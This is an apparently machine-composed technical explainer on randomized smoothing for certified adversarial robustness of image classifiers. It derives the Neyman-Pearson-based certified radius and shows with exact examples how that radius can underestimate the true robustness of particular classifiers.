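# Tight and loose certificates in randomized smoothing: why the Neyman-Pearson bound can underestimate robustness

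## Randomized smoothing and what it means for a certificate to be tight

Randomized smoothing builds a classifier whose answer provably stays the same when someone alters the input slightly. It runs an existing classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the class that gets the most votes. A formula turns the winner's share of the vote into a distance, and no change to the input shorter than that distance can alter the result. Researchers call this formula tight, meaning that nobody can improve on it. Yet *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) describes a persistent gap between the robustness that the method certifies and the robustness that classifiers show when attacked. The formula can be tight and still leave this gap because "tight" has two meanings.

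### Perturbations, distances and certificates

An image classifier assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. Each image is represented as a vector x of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation is a small vector δ that an attacker chooses so that the classifier gives x + δ a different class from x. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) uses the usual example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign.

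How small a perturbation is depends on how one measures it. Three measures are common:

- the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|;
- the ℓ2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²);
- the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest single change.

Two changes to an image can be about the same size in one distance and very different sizes in another. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, on the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The second change is about 31 times as large as the first in ℓ1, but about a thirtieth as large in ℓ∞. A guarantee for one distance therefore differs from a guarantee for another, and Gaussian noise, the usual choice for smoothing, is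 naturally suited to ℓ2.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, since a better attack may exist. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's answer stays the same for every perturbation in a stated set, usually all perturbations shorter than some length, called the certified radius. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, distinguish exact certificates, which find the precise limit of a classifier's robustness, from conservative ones, which give only a sufficient condition for it. A conservative method may fail to certify an input even when no perturbation in the set would change the classifier's answer. Exact methods exist for some neural networks, but the computation they require grows too quickly for them to be used on large ones. Smoothing can be used on large networks, but its certificates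 are conservative.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the classifier's answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that it concerns the distance to the nearest input that gets a different class, and that even an input an attacker has already altered can receive one. Experimenters therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a chosen r.

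### The smoothed classifier

Call the original model the base classifier, f. It can be any function that maps an input to a class, and for practical purposes it is a large neural network. Let ε be a random noise vector. The distribution that ε comes from is the smoothing distribution, normally a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each of the d coordinates. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often under this noise:

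g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c).

In the vote at x, the top-class probability p_A is the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B is the probability that it returns the runner-up.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. Averaging provides the protection. Near a decision boundary, an arbitrarily small step can flip the answer of f, but it barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the vote shares barely change. With σ = 0.5, shifting x by a distance of 0.1 changes the share of any class by at most 8 percentage points, whatever f is.

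More noise allows larger certified radii but makes classification less accurate, since f has to recognise noisier images. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25 gave 67% accuracy on unperturbed images, but certified accuracy was 0% at radius 1.0. Raising σ to 1.00 lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to 44% but gave a certified accuracy of 33% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0.

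We can't compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so we estimate it by running f on n noisy copies of the input (100,000 in those experiments) and taking a lower confidence bound on the share that f assigns to the most common class. The certificate then holds with high probability over the random draw of the noise (99.9% in those experiments).

### The standard radius

For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer at every input closer to x than

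R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. Half the probability lies below the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. About 90% lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28.

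With only two classes the runner-up has all the remaining votes, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula shortens to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, then R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. On the 0–255 pixel scale, this radius covers changing one pixel by about 163 levels or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each. Other vote shares at the same noise level give the following radii.

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | R for σ = 0.5 |
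|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, but slowly: going from 99% of the vote to 99.9% adds only 0.39.

With more than two classes the short form is still valid, because the runner-up can never have more than 1 − p_A, but it may give a smaller radius than the full formula. Suppose p_A = 0.9 as before, and the remaining votes are spread so that the runner-up has only 0.04. The full formula then gives 0.76 instead of 0.64. Delattre and colleagues note that it can even certify a winner without a majority. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2 it gives 0.18, where the short form gives no certificate. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless used the short form in their experiments, because it needs a confidence bound for only one class and they observed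 that most of the votes that don't go to the winner tend to go to a single other class anyway.

The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, and assumes nothing about f. The formula therefore applies to a network of any size or design, but it can underestimate how robust a particular network is.

### Two meanings of "tight"

The true radius at x is the distance to the nearest input at which this particular smoothed classifier changes its answer:

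r* = the infimum of ‖δ‖₂ over all δ with g(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

(Delattre and colleagues instead call this quantity the "certified radius" and treat R as a lower bound on it.) A valid certified radius is never larger than r*, and "tight" sounds as if it describes how much smaller the radius is.

In the first sense, a bound is tight if it is the best possible given the stated information. Cohen and colleagues proved that R is tight in this sense. For every perturbation longer than R, there is some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its prediction under that perturbation. So any larger radius based on those two numbers alone would be wrong for some classifier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, a 2022 paper on extracting more information from f, says the certificate is the tightest ["given only prediction probability"](S5).

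*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* goes on to state the radius in its short form, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is also tight only relative to the information it uses. The largest radius that can be certified from p_A = 0.9 alone is 0.64. If p_B = 0.04 is also known, the tight radius rises to 0.76.

In the second sense, a bound is tight if it equals the true radius of the particular classifier f. A bound can be tight in the first sense but not in the second, as two small classifiers illustrate. Let their inputs be single numbers, with σ = 0.5 and x = 0.

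The first classifier returns class A for inputs below 0.64 and class B for inputs at or above it. Noise moves x past 0.64 with probability 0.1, so p_A = 0.9 and R = 0.64. Smoothing does not move the boundary of a linear classifier like this one, so g changes its answer at exactly 0.64 and the certified radius equals the true radius.

The second classifier follows a construction by Cohen and colleagues, with the numbers chosen to match the first. It returns B between −0.063 and 0.063, and A everywhere else. At x = 0, the noisy input lands in this band with probability 0.1, so again p_A = 0.9 and R = 0.64. But x = 0 is the middle of the band, where that probability is highest. At any other input, the probability of B is below 0.1, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

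Somebody who knows only σ and p_A cannot tell these two classifiers apart. Any radius certified for the second from these two values must also be safe for the first, so it cannot exceed 0.64. The bound is tight in the first sense for both classifiers, but in the second sense only for the linear one. The two senses can differ because the first concerns what one can prove from σ and p_A, and the second concerns a fact about f that those values do not determine. Cohen and colleagues distinguish the two senses in a footnote to their appendix on linear classifiers. Lee and colleagues likewise call the bound tight with respect to all measurable classifiers (in effect, all classifiers), then show that assumptions about the classifier can tighten it.

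The consistent set contains every base classifier that agrees with what we have measured or assumed about f. A certificate must hold for every classifier in this set. The Neyman-Pearson certificate gives the exact worst case over all base classifiers with the measured p_A, and the measured p_B if it is used. Learning more about f removes classifiers from the set, and the certified radius grows if the worst ones are among those removed.

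Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, make the same comparison in terms of probability. They fix a distance and find the winning class's lowest share within it, both for the actual classifier and for the worst classifier in the consistent set. They call the first value the perfect certificate, and the difference between the two is the underestimation. For the band classifier at distance 0.64, the actual share never drops below 0.9 and the worst-case share is 0.5, so the underestimation is 0.4. For the linear classifier, it is zero.

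### Where the guarantee came from, and what it can lose

Researchers had tried voting over noisy copies as a defence before anyone proved a guarantee for it. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first one using differential privacy, a theory of how to add noise to computations on a database so that they reveal little about any one record. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained larger radii from the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For Gaussian noise, both guarantees were loose even in the first sense, because one can prove a larger radius from the same p_A and p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved the first tight guarantee for Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance in 2019. Li and colleagues had already given an ℓ1 bound for Laplace noise, a more sharply peaked distribution, and report that it is tight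 for two classes. The 2019 result is still the usual starting point. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates it as background, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the worst-case argument behind it to inputs that mix continuous and discrete parts.

Between the true radius and the number a certification program prints, there are three places to lose something:

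- Information loss is the part of the true radius that a certificate misses because the consistent set contains classifiers worse than f.
- Relaxation loss is the part it misses because someone has replaced the worst-case problem over that set by an easier one whose answer is never too optimistic, as in an earlier algorithm that, according to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), enlarges the set of shifted noise distributions to make the calculation manageable.
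- Sampling loss is the part it misses because p_A is an estimate from finitely many noisy copies.

The standard Gaussian formula is the exact solution to its worst-case problem, so it has no relaxation loss. The band classifier's infinite shortfall is therefore all information loss. Sampling more noisy copies would not reduce it, and neither would a better proof that uses only the same p_A.

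## The proof that the Neyman-Pearson certificate is optimal, and for which question

Finding the worst classifier in the consistent set is a minimisation problem, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma solves it exactly.

### The minimisation problem

Fix the input x and a single perturbation δ. Let X = x + ε be a noisy copy of the original input, and let Y = x + δ + ε be a noisy copy of the perturbed one. As far as the winning class A is concerned, all that matters about f is the function h that equals 1 where f returns A and 0 everywhere else. The average of h(X) over the noise, written E[h(X)], is p_A, and we have measured it. The average of h(Y) is A's share of the vote at the perturbed input. We haven't measured that, and we can't measure it for every δ an attacker might choose. The certificate puts in its place the smallest value it could have:

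minimise E[h(Y)] over all functions h with values in [0, 1] and E[h(X)] = p_A.

The actual classifier's h satisfies the constraint, so A's actual share at x + δ is at least this minimum. If the minimum is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier still predicts A there. Lee and colleagues call the result a point-wise certificate because it concerns one perturbed input. To certify a radius r, they check that the smallest of these minima over all perturbations of length at most r is above 1/2.

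The problem allows h to take values between 0 and 1, although an ordinary classifier only gives 0 or 1. If h(z) = 0.3, the classifier returns A at the point z with probability 0.3. Delattre and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, treat these intermediate values as a device for the proof. For Gaussian noise, allowing them does not change the minimum, because the minimising h takes only the values 0 and 1.

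### A case with four outcomes

Suppose the noise can produce only four different noisy inputs, with these probabilities.

| Outcome | Probability at x | Probability at x + δ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability at x + δ divided by the probability at x. Let p_A = 0.7. The classifier must then return A on outcomes whose probabilities in the second column sum to 0.7. The worst such classifier minimizes the sum of those outcomes' probabilities in the third column.

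The ratio is the amount of probability an outcome has at x + δ for each unit of probability it has at x. We therefore choose the outcomes with the lowest ratios first. Outcome 1 supplies 0.4 of the required 0.7 at x and adds 0.1 at x + δ. Outcome 2 supplies the other 0.3 and adds 0.2. The worst-case share at x + δ is 0.3. No swap that keeps the total at x at 0.7 can lower it, because anything we remove has a ratio of at most 0.67 and anything we add has a ratio of at least 1.5.

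Only one other deterministic classifier has p_A = 0.7. It returns A on outcomes 1, 3 and 4, so its share at x + δ is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8. The perturbation increases this classifier's majority, but changes the first classifier's answer if there are two classes. If we know only p_A, we must assume a share of 0.3 for both, so we can't certify either.

With p_A = 0.8, the worst classifier has to split an outcome. Outcomes 1 and 2 supply 0.7, and the missing 0.1 is half of outcome 3, so it returns A on outcome 3 with probability one half. Its probability of returning A at x + δ is then 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.45. The only deterministic classifier with p_A = 0.8 returns A on outcomes 1, 2 and 4, which gives a probability of 0.7 at x + δ. If we know that f is deterministic, the difference between 0.45 and 0.7 is relaxation loss, which arises because we allow random classifiers in order to make the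 problem easy to solve. Gaussian noise is continuous, so the worst classifier can match p_A exactly without randomizing, and this loss does not arise.

Lee and colleagues proved that when the possible noisy inputs fall into finitely many regions, each with a constant likelihood ratio, filling the regions in order of that ratio is optimal. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) write the same problem as a linear programme, a minimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints, and trace the discrete version of the lemma to a 1950 paper by Tocher.

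### The lemma in general

For continuous noise, let μ_X(z) and μ_Y(z) be the probability densities of X and Y at z, so that the likelihood ratio is μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z). Let S be the set of points where this ratio is at most t, with t chosen so that X falls in S with probability p_A. As before, S is filled with the points that have the lowest ratios until their total probability under X reaches p_A.

**Lemma.** Every function h with values in [0, 1] and E[h(X)] ≥ p_A satisfies E[h(Y)] ≥ P(Y ∈ S).

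To prove it, write 1_S(z) for the function that is 1 inside S and 0 outside, and look at the product

(h(z) − 1_S(z)) × (μ_Y(z) − t μ_X(z)).

Inside S, the first factor is zero or negative because h is at most 1, and the second is zero or negative by the definition of S. Outside S, the first factor is zero or positive because h is at least 0, and the second is positive. The product is therefore never negative. Integrating it over all z gives

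E[h(Y)] − P(Y ∈ S) ≥ t (E[h(X)] − P(X ∈ S)) ≥ 0,

which proves the lemma. Cohen and colleagues reach the same inequality by splitting the integrals into the parts inside and outside S.

The lemma requires only that E[h(X)] be at least p_A, so it still applies when we know only a lower confidence bound on p_A. A mirror-image version covers the runner-up class. Among functions whose average at x is at most p_B, the indicator of the set of points where the ratio is highest has the largest average at x + δ. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the lemma to functions with values between any two numbers a and b, which amounts to rescaling h.

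Neyman and Pearson studied how to decide whether a sample comes from a null distribution or an alternative. Among tests that raise a false alarm with probability at most 0.1, the one that detects the alternative most often raises the alarm where the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null is highest. Here the null distribution is noise around x and the alternative is noise around x + δ. The worst classifier with p_A = 0.9 returns A except on the 10% of noisy copies of x where this ratio is highest, so it is the best possible detector of δ with a 10% false-alarm rate. When p_A is all we know, we have to allow for f being such a detector for whichever δ the attacker picks.

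### Gaussian noise

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, dividing the two densities gives

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp((2δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ²),

where δᵀ(z − x) is the dot product of δ and z − x, and ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ. The position of z enters only through this dot product. Let u = δᵀ(z − x)/‖δ‖, which is how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The ratio rises as u rises, and movement at right angles to δ leaves it unchanged.

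The set where the ratio is at most t is therefore the set where u is at most c, for some constant c. This is a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The remaining steps involve only the one-dimensional variable u.

1. Under the noise at x, u is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For the half-space to have probability p_A, the boundary must lie at c = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
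2. Under the noise at x + δ, u has mean ‖δ‖ and the same standard deviation. The probability of the half-space is now Φ((c − ‖δ‖)/σ), which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). By the lemma, this is the worst-case share.
3. The worst-case share is above 1/2 exactly when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is positive, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The last line is the short form of the standard radius. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the boundary lies 0.64 from x. The worst-case share falls from 0.90 at x to 0.75 at distance 0.3, 0.50 at distance 0.64 and 0.24 at distance 1.0. The worst-case share depends on δ only through its length, so one calculation covers every perturbation of a given length. An image with 150,528 coordinates leads to the same one-dimensional problem as an input with a single coordinate, so the number of pixels doesn't affect the share either.

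The minimisation does not depend on a majority threshold, so the worst-case share can also be used for other decision rules. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* considers a safety filter that should keep flagging an input as long as the "unsafe" share stays above a small threshold τ. The radius is then σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With the same σ and p_A as before and τ = 0.2, the radius is 1.06, compared with 0.64 for a majority.

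The full formula for several classes needs a second half-space. In the worst case, class A is the half-space up to σΦ⁻¹(p_A) along δ, and the rival class is everything beyond σΦ⁻¹(1 − p_B) in the same direction. At x + δ the rival's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as its worst-case share is larger than this, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the full formula for R, which is Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues. No other class has a larger share than the runner-up at x, so the same inequality covers every rival. R is the midpoint between the two boundaries. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.04 and σ = 0.5, class A ends at 0.64 and the rival begins at 0.88, so R is 0.76, where noise centred at that point falls into both regions equally often.

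### The same bound as a limit on slope

Write ĥ(x) for the smoothed score E[h(x + ε)], the share of the vote that A gets at x. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the worst-case share turns the bound into

Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ.

This holds for every starting point, so we can swap x and x + δ to bound the change in the other direction. By the two inequalities together, Φ⁻¹(ĥ) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which means it is 1/σ-Lipschitz. This Lipschitz property is equivalent to the half-space bound.

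*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves the Lipschitz statement directly for σ = 1. The slope of ĥ in a unit direction v is the average of h(x + ε) times vᵀε. Among all functions h with average p, the slope is largest for the one that puts its 1s where vᵀε is largest, because moving any of them to a point with a smaller vᵀε lowers the slope. That function is again the indicator of a half-space, and the slope it gives is the standard Gaussian density at Φ⁻¹(p). By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is the slope of ĥ divided by this density, so its largest possible value is exactly 1.

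The same appendix contains a simpler bound, which limits the slope of ĥ itself to √(2/π), about 0.80, for σ = 1. It is correct but much weaker. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it certifies a radius of 0.25, while the Neyman-Pearson certificate gives 0.64. Subtracting 1/2 from h before bounding the slope halves the constant and doubles the radius to 0.50. Even then, the radius can't exceed 1.25σ, while the Neyman-Pearson radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. This is because a vote share near 100% can't fall as steeply as one near 50%, but the simpler bound applies the same slope limit to both.

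The Lipschitz form also makes the information loss easier to picture, because measuring p_A gives the height of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) at x but not its slope. In the running example, Φ⁻¹(ĥ) starts at 1.28, and the certificate allows for a fall of 2 per unit of distance until it reaches zero at 0.64. If the actual classifier's value fell by at most 1 per unit in every direction, A would keep its majority to a distance of at least 1.28.

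### Theorem 2 and the order of its quantifiers

Cohen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that R is tight. If p_A + p_B ≤ 1, then for every perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has the given class probabilities at x but its smoothed version doesn't return A at x + δ. The proof builds this classifier from the two half-spaces in Theorem 1 and assigns other classes to the gap between them. The assumption is harmless because if the two bounds added up to more than 1, one could lower the bound on p_B to 1 − p_A and get a larger radius.

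The theorem rules out certifying any region that extends beyond the ball, whatever its shape. For every δ outside the ball, some consistent classifier fails at δ, so even a ball with a bulge in a direction that seems unimportant cannot be certified.

However, the proof fixes the perturbation first and then builds a classifier for it, so different perturbations can require different classifiers. For example, with two-dimensional inputs, two classes, σ = 0.5 and x at the origin, one classifier might return A when the first coordinate is below 0.64, and another when the second coordinate is below 0.64. Both have p_A = 0.9 and a certified radius of 0.64. The perturbation (0.7, 0) changes the first smoothed classifier's prediction but leaves p_A at 0.9 for the second. The perturbation (0, 0.7) does the reverse.

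Each of these classifiers is safe against many perturbations outside the certified ball. The first one gives the same prediction for every perturbation whose first coordinate is below 0.64, whatever its length. At a length of 1.28, twice the certified radius, only perturbations within 60 degrees of the first axis change its prediction. The consistent set contains a half-space classifier like this for every direction, so the intersection of their safe regions is a ball, even though no single safe region is round.

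A single classifier can't be the worst case in two directions. In the proof of the lemma, equality requires the product to be zero almost everywhere, and for Gaussian noise this forces h to be 1 on the half-space for δ and 0 off it. So the h that attains the minimum for a given δ is unique up to a set of probability zero, and a different direction needs a different half-space. Theorem 2 therefore shows that for each perturbation just outside the ball, some classifier fails at that perturbation. The stronger claim that one classifier fails at all of them is false.

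### Linear classifiers

A two-class linear classifier f returns one class where wᵀx + b is positive and the other where it is negative. Each class occupies a half-space, so f is itself the worst case in the lemma. Cohen and colleagues show that the certified radius is therefore exact. The noise is symmetric, so most noisy copies of x lie on the same side of the boundary as x, and the smoothed classifier g agrees with f everywhere. The top-class probability p_A is Φ(D/σ), where D = |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖ is the distance from x to the boundary. Substituting this into R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives R = D, the true radius.

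For a linear classifier, the certified radius does not depend on the noise level σ. With w = (3, 4), b = 5 and x at the origin, the boundary is at distance 1. If σ = 0.5, the boundary is two standard deviations away, so p_A is 0.977 and the radius is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If σ = 1, the boundary is one standard deviation away, so p_A falls to 0.841, but the radius is still 1.

For two classes and Gaussian noise, the converse also holds, so the standard radius equals the true radius only when f is linear. This follows from the uniqueness of the minimiser. If f isn't linear, even after we ignore sets of probability zero, then its share of the vote for A is strictly above the worst-case share for every δ, and so strictly above 1/2 at every point at distance R. The share varies continuously, so A keeps its majority some way beyond R in every direction, and the standard radius is an underestimate.

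### What optimality leaves open about a given network

A claimed radius larger than R for the same p_A, p_B and Gaussian noise is either wrong or relies on another fact about f. The optimality proof doesn't estimate how far the true radius extends beyond R. The continuity argument shows that the true radius exceeds R for a two-class network with a curved boundary, but not by how much. The difference could be a thousandth of R, or it could be infinite, as it was for the band classifier.

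Whether the worst case is a reasonable one to guard against is a separate question. The half-space for δ would be a strange image classifier, since it depends only on one weighted sum of the pixels and would be nearly useless on other images. It belongs to the consistent set because the measurement concerns a single input and does not constrain f elsewhere. This is a reason to think the bound is pessimistic for a trained network. But Cohen and colleagues count the absence of assumptions as an advantage, since it is unclear which kinds of good behaviour one could safely assume of modern networks. A network could also be close to a half-space in the region where the noise falls, whatever it does on other images, and then the pessimism would be justified.

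Excluding the half-space requires measuring or proving something that it violates. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the gradient of p_A at x. If the gradient is less steep than the half-space requires, the worst classifier needs a second wrong-class region on the opposite side of x. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, instead restrict the minimisation to functions h that respect a known symmetry of the model. Both papers still use the lemma's method, but the bound changes because the set of consistent classifiers is smaller.

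## Exact calculations on constructed classifiers: how far off the bound can be

For two classes and Gaussian noise, every base classifier that isn't linear has a true radius larger than its certified radius. When the classes have simple shapes, we can calculate how much larger. In the examples below, the input x is at the origin, and we size each shape so that f returns the winning class A on 90% of noisy copies. They all have the same certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28σ. A linear classifier with its boundary 1.28σ from x has a true radius equal to this certified radius, so we use it as the benchmark.

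### A slab and an interval

Let class A fill the slab of points whose first coordinate lies between −1.645σ and 1.645σ, and let class B fill the rest. Noise carries x out of the slab on each side with probability 0.05, so p_A = 0.9. If an attacker moves x by s standard deviations along the first axis, A's share of the vote becomes

Φ(1.645 − s) + Φ(1.645 + s) − 1.

Moving along the other axes does not change the share. It reaches one half at s = 1.644, so the true radius is about 1.64σ, 28% larger than the certified radius.

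The extra distance comes from the position of the errors. The linear classifier has all its errors on one side of x, so a step in that direction makes all of them more likely. In the slab, a step towards one face makes errors beyond that face more likely and errors beyond the other less likely, and near x the two effects almost cancel. Moving 0.1σ lowers the vote by about 0.2 percentage points for the slab and about 1.9 for the linear classifier. The slab's faces are flat, so curvature does not cause the difference.

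Now let class B occupy only the points whose first coordinate is between σ and 1.57σ, with A everywhere else. This interval also has probability 0.1 at x. B's probability is highest when the noise is centred on the middle of the interval, 1.28σ from x, where it reaches only 22%. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A everywhere, and its true radius is infinite.

The band classifier described earlier also had an infinite true radius, but its input sat inside the wrong class. Here f is right at x and the errors lie to one side, as they do for the linear classifier. The nearest error is even closer than in the linear case, at σ instead of 1.28σ. The interval classifier is more robust because it labels the region beyond 1.57σ as A, while the linear classifier labels it as B. Noise around x reaches that region only 5.9% of the time, but this rises to 39% once the attacker has moved x by 1.28σ.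 In exchange, the interval classifier labels the stretch between σ and 1.28σ as B, which has the same 5.9% probability at x but only 11% after the move. The swap leaves p_A unchanged and lowers the probability of B at the perturbed input by 28 percentage points.

No correction factor could therefore fix the formula. Doubling R would give a false guarantee for the linear classifier and the slab, and the doubled value would still be finite for the interval, whose true radius is infinite.

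### A ball around the input

Let class A fill a ball centred on x, again sized to contain 90% of the noisy samples. The results depend on the number of coordinates, d.

| d | Distance from x to the boundary of f | True radius | True radius divided by certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6σ | 1.6σ | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.0σ | 2.6σ | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10.9σ | 4.4σ | 3.4 |
| 3,072 | 56.3σ | 10.1σ | 7.9 |
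| 150,528 | 388.9σ | 26.5σ | 20.7 |

The true radius grows roughly as the fourth root of d. To see why, look at the squared length of the noise vector. Its average is dσ², and its standard deviation is σ²√(2d). The ball contains 90% of the noise, so its squared radius exceeds dσ² by about 1.28 of those standard deviations. In high dimensions a fixed perturbation is nearly at right angles to almost every noise vector, so a perturbation of length s adds about s² to the squared length. A loses its majority when this addition uses up the margin:

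s² ≈ 1.28σ²√(2d), which gives s ≈ 1.35σd^(1/4).

For d = 3,072 the approximation gives 10.0σ, against 10.1σ from the full calculation.

The same picture explains why g changes its answer at about 10σ when the boundary of f is 56σ away. Most noisy copies lie about 55σ from x, almost entirely sideways to the perturbation. That far off the axis, the ball's surface has curved back so much that it is only about 10σ away in the direction of the perturbation. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* contains a theorem about this classifier that agrees with the calculation. For any constant c, no method can certify a radius of c√d once d is large enough, because the smoothed classifier changes its answer within that distance.

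The last rows of the table show two gaps, and only the first is due to the certificate. Between 1.28σ and 10.1σ, the smoothed classifier is robust but the formula doesn't certify it. Between 10.1σ and 56.3σ, the base classifier still returns A but the smoothed one doesn't, so no better proof can recover that distance. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) examines the second gap. It proves that smoothing with enough noise shrinks any bounded class region, and it calculates when a ball disappears altogether. With two classes, a ball of radius 1 vanishes from the smoothed classifier once σ exceeds about 0.65 in three dimensions and about 0.14 in 50 dimensions.

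They also study a class that fills a cone, with the input on the cone's axis, and compare the certified radius with the distance to the boundary of f. In 25 dimensions, with the best choice of σ, the certified radius is at most 84% of that distance when the cone's sides make an angle of 80 degrees with its axis, and at most 49% when the angle is 10 degrees. These percentages include the effects of both the shrinkage and the information loss.

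The ball is also an odd model of an image class. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. With σ = 0.5, the ball needs a radius of 28.2, but every such image with pixel values between 0 and 1 is within 27.7 of uniform mid-grey. A ball of that radius centred on mid-grey therefore contains every possible image, and f would make errors only on noisy copies that are no longer valid images. The factor of 7.9 is correct for the ball, but it would be a poor guess for a network.

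### The perfect certificate and the underestimation

The true radius is one way to express the shortfall. The underestimation of Ettedgui and colleagues expresses it as a difference in vote share at a fixed distance ε. In symbols, their perfect certificate is

PC(ε) = the infimum, over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, of P(f(x + δ + noise) = A).

An ordinary certificate, NC(ε), takes this infimum over every classifier in the consistent set as well. Their underestimation function is the difference,

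ν(ε) = PC(ε) − NC(ε).

It is never negative, because f belongs to the consistent set. For Gaussian noise and p_A = 0.9, NC(1.28σ) is 0.5, and the four shapes give the following values.

| Shape | Where the errors lie | True radius | PC(1.28σ) | ν(1.28σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | on one side, without end | 1.28σ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Slab | on two opposite sides | 1.64σ | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Interval | on one side, ending at 1.57σ | infinite | 0.78 | 0.28 |
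| Ball, d = 3,072 | in every direction | 10.1σ | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The two measures rank the interval and the ball differently. A single value of ν describes only one distance, so it can't replace the true radius. At 1.28σ, an attack barely reduces A's share with the ball, so the underestimation is close to the largest value possible at that distance, even though an attack of 10.1σ succeeds. At 20σ the order reverses. A's actual share with the ball is almost zero, as the certificate allows, but its share with the interval is still 78%.

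All four rows have the same worst-case bound, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* writes as a function of the smoothed score alone. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves that, under Gaussian noise, the Taylor series of the smoothed score at any one point determines the score everywhere. That series is built from the score's value and all its derivatives at the point, but the bound uses only the value, p_A.

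The slope at x would be enough to distinguish the half-space from the other shapes. In the worst direction, the half-space's share falls by 17.5 percentage points per σ and the interval's by 12.5, while the initial slope is zero for the slab and the ball. Distinguishing the slab from the ball requires at least the second derivative, which measures how quickly the share starts to fall once x has moved.

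### Curved boundaries

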